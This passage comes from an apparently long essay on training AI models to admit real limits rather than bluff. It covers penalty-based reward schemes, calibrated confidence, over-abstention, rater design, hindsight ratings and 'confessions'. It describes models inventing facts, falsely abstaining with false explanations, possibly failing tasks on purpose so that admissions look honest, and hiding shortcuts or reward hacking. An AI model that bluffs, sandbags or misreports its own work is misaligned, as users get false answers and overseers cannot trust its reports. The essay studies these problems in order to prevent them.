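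The two studies differ in their models and questions. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, such as the years in which a particular person was vice president of Mexico. Models may be better at detecting that they lack a fact than at detecting an error in a chain of reasoning, but neither study tested that explanation.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a stated penalty would make a developer more willing to adopt a method that reduces false answers. In this method, the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

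| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with double-checking | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same with double-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Double-checking lowered all four models' scores on ordinary accuracy but raised their scores when the grading penalized errors. A developer competing on accuracy would probably reject the method, even though it reduced the number of false answers from every model.

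### Training with penalties

Instructions had little effect in *Honesty over Accuracy*, so the researchers built the penalty into training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, is ordinary RLVR with the three-way score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer.

They first trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, using a different penalty for each copy. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so it had learned roughly which puzzles it couldn't solve.

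At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. At that penalty, answering loses points on average unless the model is right at least about 95% of the time. The model may have learned to abstain before it became good enough at the puzzles to benefit from answering.

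The method also worked on competition mathematics with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, though less cleanly.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 1 removed almost half the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by only one percentage point. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but also about 25 points of correct ones, so about seven correct answers were lost for every error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not for homework help.

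The researchers also trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. Its behavior shifted in the right direction, but only weakly, and it did worse than the models trained separately for each penalty. A company that wanted both a bold homework helper and a cautious medical assistant might therefore have to train two models.

All of these questions had correct answers, and the prompts told the model it could say "I don't know". The cautious behavior carried over from one set of medical questions to another, but the experiments don't show whether it would extend to admitting that a file is missing. "I don't know" also scores 0 whether or not the response includes a next step for the user, so a model gets no extra reward in training for asking for the missing spreadsheet.

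### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead ask the model to answer and state the probability that its answer is correct. The reward should be designed so that the model scores best on average when it states that probability honestly. One rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the square of the difference between that score and the stated probability.

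Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it loses nothing when right and a full point when wrong, for an average loss of 0.40. If it says 60%, it loses 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.24. The average loss is smallest at 60%, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right.

Under this rule, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct scores p² on average, which is never below zero, so it has no reason to abstain. Training would therefore produce answers with honest confidence estimates rather than admissions that the model cannot answer. The user, or a program, must then decide which answers are too uncertain to use.

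*Honesty over Accuracy* compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained to state its confidence. The two did equally well when errors were not penalized, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they were, especially when the penalty was high. This is not surprising, because Reinforced Hesitation directly trains the decision whether to answer, whereas the other method relies on stated confidence that must be accurate near the threshold for answering.

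It is also somewhat unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

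In the four models that did not reason at length, the confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.51 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability each model assigned internally to its chosen option separated them better, scoring between 0.62 and 0.80. Kumaran did not train any models with a confidence reward, so the result doesn't show that such training fails. It does mean developers should check stated confidence against correct answers on new questions before they rely on it.

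### When models abstain too much

If abstaining is safe and answering is risky, a model may stop doing things it can do. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) show that just offering the option to abstain can have this effect. They gave three models logic questions with the options "True" and "False", then asked the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option, though every question had a definite answer. Adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the extra option had little effect.

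Models chose an irrelevant third option, such as "Cerulean", almost as often as they chose "Unknown". One model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues argue that models have learned to imitate the look of abstention, and that their abstentions do not always reflect uncertainty.

To test whether the models could have answered the questions they had abstained on, the researchers repeated those questions without the third option. The models got about 66% right, whereas random guessing between two options would get 50%. If the models could answer some of the questions and guessed the rest at random, they could answer only about a third. Abstaining at 66% accuracy would be too cautious if a wrong answer lost 1 point, but correct if it lost 3. The researchers had not stated any penalty, so the models could not determine whether abstaining was right.

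The models' written reasoning provides stronger evidence of false abstentions. In 40.6% of these cases, an automatic reader found that the reasoning had reached the correct answer before the model chose "Unknown". Yet when the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanation was almost always that the question was unanswerable. Some false abstentions therefore come with a false explanation, which makes them harder for users to detect.

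Reinforced Hesitation also produced some unnecessary abstentions. When the copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on a logic puzzle, the researchers asked it again. Repeated attempts raised its share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it could solve many of the puzzles it had first declined. This suggests that retrying is a simple remedy, because developers can see which questions the model declined, whereas they couldn't pick out those questions if it had given confident wrong answers instead.

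Other abstentions are well judged. The SimpleQA scores in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues imply that Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When the researchers told it always to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about a quarter of the extra guesses right, so abstaining on those questions scores better than guessing if each wrong answer loses 1 point or more.

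The risk of too much abstention is therefore a reason to choose penalties carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping 1-or-0 grading. Developers can also test each request in two versions, such as one with the payroll spreadsheet missing and one with it attached. Saying the file is missing earns 1 point when it is missing and 0 when it is attached. A correct total from the attached file earns 1, and an invented or incorrect total loses 3 points in either version. A model that always says the file is missing would average 0.5, and one that always gives a total would average −1 even if it read every attached file correctly. Only a model that checks whether the file is there can average 1.

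## How to collect human feedback that does not punish honest admissions

A scoring rule needs a correct answer to grade against. Many requests have none, so developers still rely on people to judge the replies. To avoid punishing honest admissions, developers can change what raters know, which questions raters answer, when they rate, or how their ratings are used in training.

### Before anyone rates a reply

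The simplest change is to tell raters how to judge an admission. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes as the largest recent public collections of human preferences, show how a company can do this. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released 40,476 pairs of replies rated by more than 6,400 people, along with the raters' instructions. Several of the rules protect honest admissions:

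- A reply to an impossible request can get the top score for helpfulness if it gives useful context and reasons.
- A reply that declines because the question is about events after the model's training loses no points, provided it explains this correctly.
- If a question rests on a false premise or has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the reply that points this out.
- Raters tick a box for an "unwarranted refusal", which separates false admissions from true ones.

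These rules would never apply to the payroll request, because raters first flag requests that are beyond the models' abilities. One listed example is a request to summarize an attached file whose text isn't in the conversation. Flagged requests aren't rated, so raters never choose between an admission and a bluff. If a user of the finished assistant forgets to attach a file, the reward model has to score the replies using what it learned from other requests, where the fuller answer was often better. A developer could avoid this gap by sending flagged requests to a separate group of raters instead of dropping them.

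Cleaning the data can remove more of the comparisons in which an assistant admits it cannot do something. Wang and colleagues dropped a pair of replies if any rater marked both invalid. They also kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those still differed too much. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals, including those based on a lack of capability, are a recurring cause of disagreement, so filtering out disagreement may discard some of these comparisons.

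Reward models trained on the new data scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two standard tests, about ten percentage points above the best earlier results. But the researchers didn't collect comparison ratings without the rules on admissions, so the scores don't show the effect of those rules. The best sign that instructions to raters affect the finished model is still OpenAI's suspicion that InstructGPT hedged too much because raters had been told to reward humility. That case also suggests that raters should be told to reward doubt only when it is justified.

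Developers can also hire people who can check the answers. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming questions, and let them use a search engine but not an AI assistant. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had similar instructions but still missed about nine in ten errors in authoritative answers, so permission to check is not enough. Asking raters to give the source of each important figure might work better. The payroll total has no public source, so even an expert would need the spreadsheet, or proof that none arrived, to check it.

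Writing new instructions for raters costs little, but changing them late is expensive. Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at about $500,000, with the data typically arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. Teams use the first batches to refine the instructions and often throw much of that data away. They also have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

Raters also need to see some replies that contain an admission, or they cannot choose one. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected candidate replies from 30 models under varied instructions, one of which invited the model to answer "I don't know" if necessary. A developer could give a similar instruction to the model it is training. This would be better than borrowing admissions from other models because, as Lambert explains, preference data work best when the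 replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

### While people rate

Raters who can't see what the assistant received have to guess whether an admission is true. The rating screen could show a short record, such as "Files received: none. Tools available: none." Developers already have this information, so showing it should take little work. There appears to be no published test of whether it changes ratings. It should help most with admissions about missing files and tools, since a record can't show whether the assistant lacks a skill or a piece of knowledge.

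#### Separate scores

A single overall rating mixes honesty with usefulness, and raters can interpret it differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. The same rater's standards can also change. In PRISM, a model said it had no strong opinion on whether Kanye is a good role model. One participant saw this reply twice and rated it 87 one time and 54 the other. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the participant saw it as balanced once and evasive the other time. They recommend that raters score specific qualities separately.

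UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, does this with an AI judge instead of people. The judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 on following instructions, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Melikidze and colleagues reprint the scoring guides. The honesty scale is roughly as follows.

| Score | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confident and entirely wrong |
| 2 | Confident with major errors, or entirely wrong but unsure |
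| 3 | "I don't know", or confident with small errors |
| 4 | Correct but unsure |
| 5 | Correct and confident, or exact about where it may be wrong |

This scale places "I don't know" two points above a confident falsehood, which reverses their order in the satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected. But it combines honesty and knowledge in one score, so "I don't know" can't score above 3 even when it is true, and it gets the same 3 when the model could have answered correctly.

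The benefit of separate scores can disappear when a developer merges them. Suppose a judge knows that the payroll file is missing and gives a response with an invented total 2 for following instructions and 1 for everything else, an average of 1.25. A response that admits the file is missing might get 1 for following instructions, 3 for honesty, 5 for truthfulness and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 3. But if the judge believes the invented total, that response might get three 5s and a 3, an average of 4.5, and the admission loses again. Separate scores help raters say what is wrong with a bluff only if they already know the facts.

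Melikidze and colleagues trained models on data scored this way and improved the models' results on TruthfulQA and other general tests. Their experiments compared ways of choosing which replies to score while keeping the scoring guides the same, so the results don't show whether separate scores made models more willing to admit a limit. Human raters also take longer to give separate scores. An AI judge is cheaper but may overlook the same problems as the models it scores.

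#### A "cannot judge" option

A rater who can't check either answer may choose an invented total over an admission that the assistant can't provide one, because the total looks complete. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty. They cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the results. They also advise developers to track how often raters choose these answers, since frequent use may point to unclear requests or criteria.

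Suppose that 30 of 100 raters notice that the file is missing and choose the admission, while the other 70 choose the made-up total. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the made-up total scores 0.85 above the admission. Now suppose that raters can also answer "cannot judge", and that 50 of the 70 do so because they had no real basis for their choice. The made-up total then loses by 20 to 30 and scores 0.41 below the admission. If only 10 of those 50 answer "cannot judge", the made-up total still wins by 60 to 30.

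An option to say "I can't tell which reply is better" depends on raters recognizing what they don't know, and a confident answer makes that harder. Some raters may also choose it to skip difficult work. A developer should not count these responses as ties, because a tie means the replies are equally good. Sending them to someone who can check the replies would make better use of the information.

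Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested the option on data for reward models. They also suggest testing raters' consistency by showing them some items again. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. More thorough checks add 15–25% to the cost, or more than 50% for research-grade data. It is still unclear whether filtering out inconsistent ratings improves reward models. Filtering would not remove a consistent bias, because a rater who chooses the bluff every time would pass the check.

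### After the outcome is known

People could rate a reply once they know how it turned out. The owner who receives the invented total would give a different rating after hearing from the accountant. But people may not come back to rate the reply, and if they do, the developer may already be training a different model, for which the old replies are less useful.

*RLHS* simulates the outcome of advice so that raters don't have to wait for it. The method is based on the idea that people who rate advice immediately are rating a prediction of how it will turn out, which an assistant can raise by making the advice sound better than it is. In hindsight simulation, a real or simulated user reads the advice and makes a decision, a second model simulates what would follow, and the rater sees this result before giving a score. The second model doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't improve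 the simulated result of a bad purchase by praising the product.

The researchers also work out how much a rater can miss by seeing only part of the future. Suppose each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. If the rater sees N steps ahead, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two replies by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

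With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when the rater sees no future steps, as in ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 1.1 when the rater sees 20 steps ahead and 0.05 when the rater sees 50. The calculation assumes that the outcomes shown are accurate.

#### Training the assistants

The researchers built three settings in which an assistant gave advice on shopping, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping setting, it advised on three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the features, and some were marked "not specified", so it didn't know those either.

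A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users, their ratings and the outcomes. For each setting, it produced 11,000 comparisons for training and validation. The researchers then trained small Llama models on ratings given either immediately or after the outcome.

They measured how well each purchase served the user. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

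When trained on immediate ratings, the Llama-2 assistant had a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average purchase scored −0.71. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised the purchase score to 0.18. The method still worked when the much smaller assistant model simulated the outcomes, with a purchase score of 0.12. In one example, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the three televisions had it, and the one trained on later ratings said that none did.

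Some of this honesty carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original Llama-3 model averaged 0.44. After training on the shopping task alone, it averaged 0.43 with immediate ratings and 0.50 with hindsight ratings.

#### Testing them with people

The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. The participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

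| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The more honest assistant was almost as popular as the less honest one at first and much more popular later. This is encouraging but doesn't show that people will accept an assistant's admission that it can't answer, because an honest reply such as "None of these has 8K" is bad news but still answers the question. The researchers did not report separate results for features the assistant didn't know about.

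People who bought nothing also received no further information. If an assistant says that the listing doesn't give the resolution, a careful shopper may leave and never find out that a bluff would have led to a bad purchase. Hindsight then lowers the rating of the bluff without raising the rating of the admission. For the payroll request, a fairer simulation would show the rater the accountant's figure after the bluff, and the owner attaching the file and getting the right total after the admission.

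The researchers acknowledge that some outcomes are too complex for a simple simulation. A simulator could probably predict what happens when someone buys the wrong television, but predicting how career advice affects someone over five years would be harder.

### Correcting the data or the reward

A developer with a finished dataset can correct a known bias by adding examples. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that models may reward too much: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to write versions of the same reply with more or less of one feature, then compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed more than half the time on jargon and on vagueness.

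The researchers then trained the reward models further on added pairs in which they had marked the version with the exaggerated feature as the loser. Disagreement fell to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Results on a general test changed little.

The result for vagueness is closest to the payroll problem, because an assistant can conceal that a file is missing by making general remarks about how payroll works. None of the added pairs involved an admission, but a developer could easily make some by taking a request with a spreadsheet attached and copying it without the file. The developer would rank the correct total above "No spreadsheet came with your message" for the original request, and reverse the ranking for the copy. Both versions are necessary, since a reward model trained only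 on the copy could learn to favor the admission whether or not it was true.

#### Corrections for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favor high stated confidence, tested two corrections that need no additional correct answers. The first continues the reward model's training on four versions of each comparison, with high or low confidence attached to the chosen and the rejected reply. Training minimizes:

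−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

R is the reward, and σ applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference in brackets. This formula trains the reward model to favor high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones.

The second correction leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the reply, and compares that score, r, with a running average of recent scores, a. The final reward is:

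r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the running average is 2, the formula gives these rewards.

| Score for the reply itself | Says it is 90% sure | Says it is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

High confidence is now rewarded only when the reply scores above average. In tests of two small models on six question sets, both methods generally made stated confidence a better guide to correctness and kept accuracy about the same or improved it. In one case, the first method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on school mathematics by 6.44 percentage points.

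Both corrections can remove a bias that the reward model has added, but they can't undo raters' own preference for bluffs, because they rely on the existing ratings to determine which replies are good. This is a serious weakness when dealing with admissions of inability. If raters chose the invented payroll total, the first method would teach the reward model to favor a confident version of it. If the total scores above average, the second method would reward the assistant more for claiming to be certain.

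### Confessions outside the main reward

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a way to reward honesty without changing how raters judge the main answer. After the model answers, they ask it for a "confession", an account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A separate reward depends only on whether the confession is honest. Confessing to a bad answer doesn't change the reward for that answer.

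A model has one less reason to hide a fault if it can admit it in a separate confession without being penalized. In a small training run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned when its written reasoning was penalized. The researchers who used confessions trained a version of GPT-5 to give them and tested it on problems that included invented facts and reward hacking. When its main answer was dishonest or left out shortcomings, the model often admitted this in the confession, and training improved its confessions modestly.

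However, the main reward can still favor bluffing. The payroll owner could receive "$48,210" even though the confession discloses that no spreadsheet arrived. The confession helps only if someone reads it, or if software uses it to warn the owner or request a new answer. Confessions also take extra computation and need a judge that can tell honest ones from false ones. They can't reveal mistakes the model doesn't recognize.

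### Which remedies have direct evidence

No published study has tested whether any of these remedies changes how people rate true admissions compared with bluffs. Reinforced Hesitation, the scoring method described earlier, changed how often models abstained, but it used questions with known answers.

| Remedy | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Instructions and expert raters | General accuracy of reward models, and OpenAI's observation about hedging |
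| Record of files and tools | No published test |
| Separate scores | General quality and accuracy |
| "Cannot judge" option | Opinion surveys |
| Ratings after the outcome | Quality of advice, including some cases with unknown facts |
| Added pairs | Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness |
| Corrections for confidence | Numerical confidence attached to answers |
| Confessions | Admitting faults after giving an answer |

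Showing raters the record of files and tools is untested, but it would be among the easiest ideas to try. A developer could show the record to a random half of the raters and compare how often each half chose the bluff.

### A rating form for the missing file

The form below illustrates how a developer could combine several of these remedies. Raters see the owner's request, one reply, and a record of the files and tools the assistant had. When a file did arrive, they also see the correct total. They can answer "cannot judge" to any question.

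| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the reply give the correct total? | Yes: 3. No: 0 |
| 2. Did it give an invented or wrong figure? | No: 0. Yes, but as a guess: −1. Yes, as a fact: −3 |
| 3. Did it say it couldn't do the task or didn't know the answer? | No: 0. Yes, and the record supports this: 1. Yes, but the record contradicts it: −2 |
| 4. Did it offer a next step that would work? | Yes: 1. No: 0 |
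| 5. How satisfied would you be, from 1 to 5? | (Rating − 1) / 4 |

The next table applies the form to seven replies, using made-up satisfaction ratings that favor confident totals. In the first four, the owner forgot to attach the file. In the last three, the file was attached and the correct total was $61,300.

| File | Reply | Questions 1–4 | Satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | "The March payroll came to $48,210." | −3 | 5, worth 1 | −2 |
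| Missing | "I'm not certain, but it was probably about $48,000." | −1 | 3, worth 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Missing | "I don't know what the March payroll was." | 1 | 1, worth 0 | 1 |
| Missing | "No spreadsheet came with your message. If you attach it, I'll add up the total." | 2 | 2, worth 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Attached | "The March payroll came to $61,300." | 3 | 5, worth 1 | 4 |
| Attached | "The March payroll came to $48,210." | −3 | 5, worth 1 | −2 |
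| Attached | "No spreadsheet came with your message." | −2 | 1, worth 0 | −2 |

Three people would complete the form for each reply, and the developer would average their totals, leaving out anyone who couldn't judge. If two couldn't judge, a specialist would decide. If one rater ignored the record and believed the bluff, that rater would give it 3 points for correctness and 1 for satisfaction, raising the average from −2 to 0, still below 2.25. If the screen showed no record, all three might give the bluff 4 points.

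The developer would then train a reward model to predict the average total from the conversation, the record and the reply, and use that prediction as the main model's reward in reinforcement learning. The developer has to train the reward model on the totals themselves, because wins and losses alone would not show how much worse a bluff is than a bare "I don't know".

The satisfaction rating in question 5 is still useful in this form because it discourages unnecessary hedging. Suppose the file is attached but the model isn't sure it added the rows correctly. A plain answer scores 4 if right and −2 if wrong. A hedged answer with a satisfaction rating of 3 scores 3.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong. The plain answer therefore has a higher expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. Without question 5, a hedged answer would score the same as a plain one when right and higher when wrong,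 so the model would learn to hedge everything.

Developers can adjust the point values, and a medical service might want a larger penalty for invented facts. The form works only if the developer can establish what the assistant had access to and what the right answer was. It could handle cases such as missing files and broken tools, but it would be much less reliable for an obscure historical question.

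### How rewards for admissions can teach false ones

If a developer used this form only on requests with missing files, a reply that reported a missing spreadsheet and offered to calculate the total once it arrived would always earn about 2.25 points, so the assistant could learn to write that reply without checking for the file. Falsely claiming to be unable to do something is also an easy way to avoid a long or difficult task.

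Some of the training requests must therefore be ones the developer knows the assistant can fulfill. For files, the paired requests described earlier, with and without the spreadsheet, are an easy way to do this. Without such requests, false admissions can rise along with true ones, as they did when researchers reminded image-editing models that they could refuse.

Claims about missing skills are harder to verify. If an assistant says it can't read a scanned table, a developer could run the same request several times to see if any attempt succeeds. A success shows that the claim was false, but repeated failure doesn't prove it true. A model in training might also learn to fail on purpose, because failure would make its admission look honest. To reduce this risk, the developer could test the request on an earlier copy that never received a reward for admissions, although that copy may lack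 skills the new one has.

Wang and colleagues had human raters give the lowest correctness score to a reply that made no attempt "for no good reason". But raters can apply that rule only if they know what the assistant could have done. When nobody knows, giving an admission little or no bonus is safer than rewarding a claim that no one can check.

### Whether this overrides what users want

A critic could object that developers have no right to overrule their users. If people choose a confident answer over an admission that the assistant can't help, training it to admit its limits anyway may seem paternalistic.

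What people say they want is also evidence of their preferences, alongside the replies they choose. In the study by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, participants who mostly chose false replies also agreed strongly that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information. PRISM's participants stated what they wanted from an AI before they rated any replies. A developer has to decide whether such statements or the votes should count for more, even if the decision is simply to follow the votes.

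Ratings collected after the outcome weaken the objection further, because they are still the users' own judgments. In the shopping study, users regretted 64% of the decisions they made with the less honest assistant. If the owner gives a thumbs-up to an invented payroll total and complains about it a week later, both reactions express the owner's preferences, but the complaint is based on better information.

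This reply has limits. Someone writing a story may want invented payroll figures, and someone planning a budget may prefer a rough guess to nothing. An assistant can serve both by giving the figure and saying clearly that it is made up or a guess. Developers could also cite the fact that people say they want accuracy to justify an assistant that is too cautious to be useful. Keeping user satisfaction in the reward, as question 5 does, gives users some protection against that, and publishing the point values would let them see how much their satisfaction counts.
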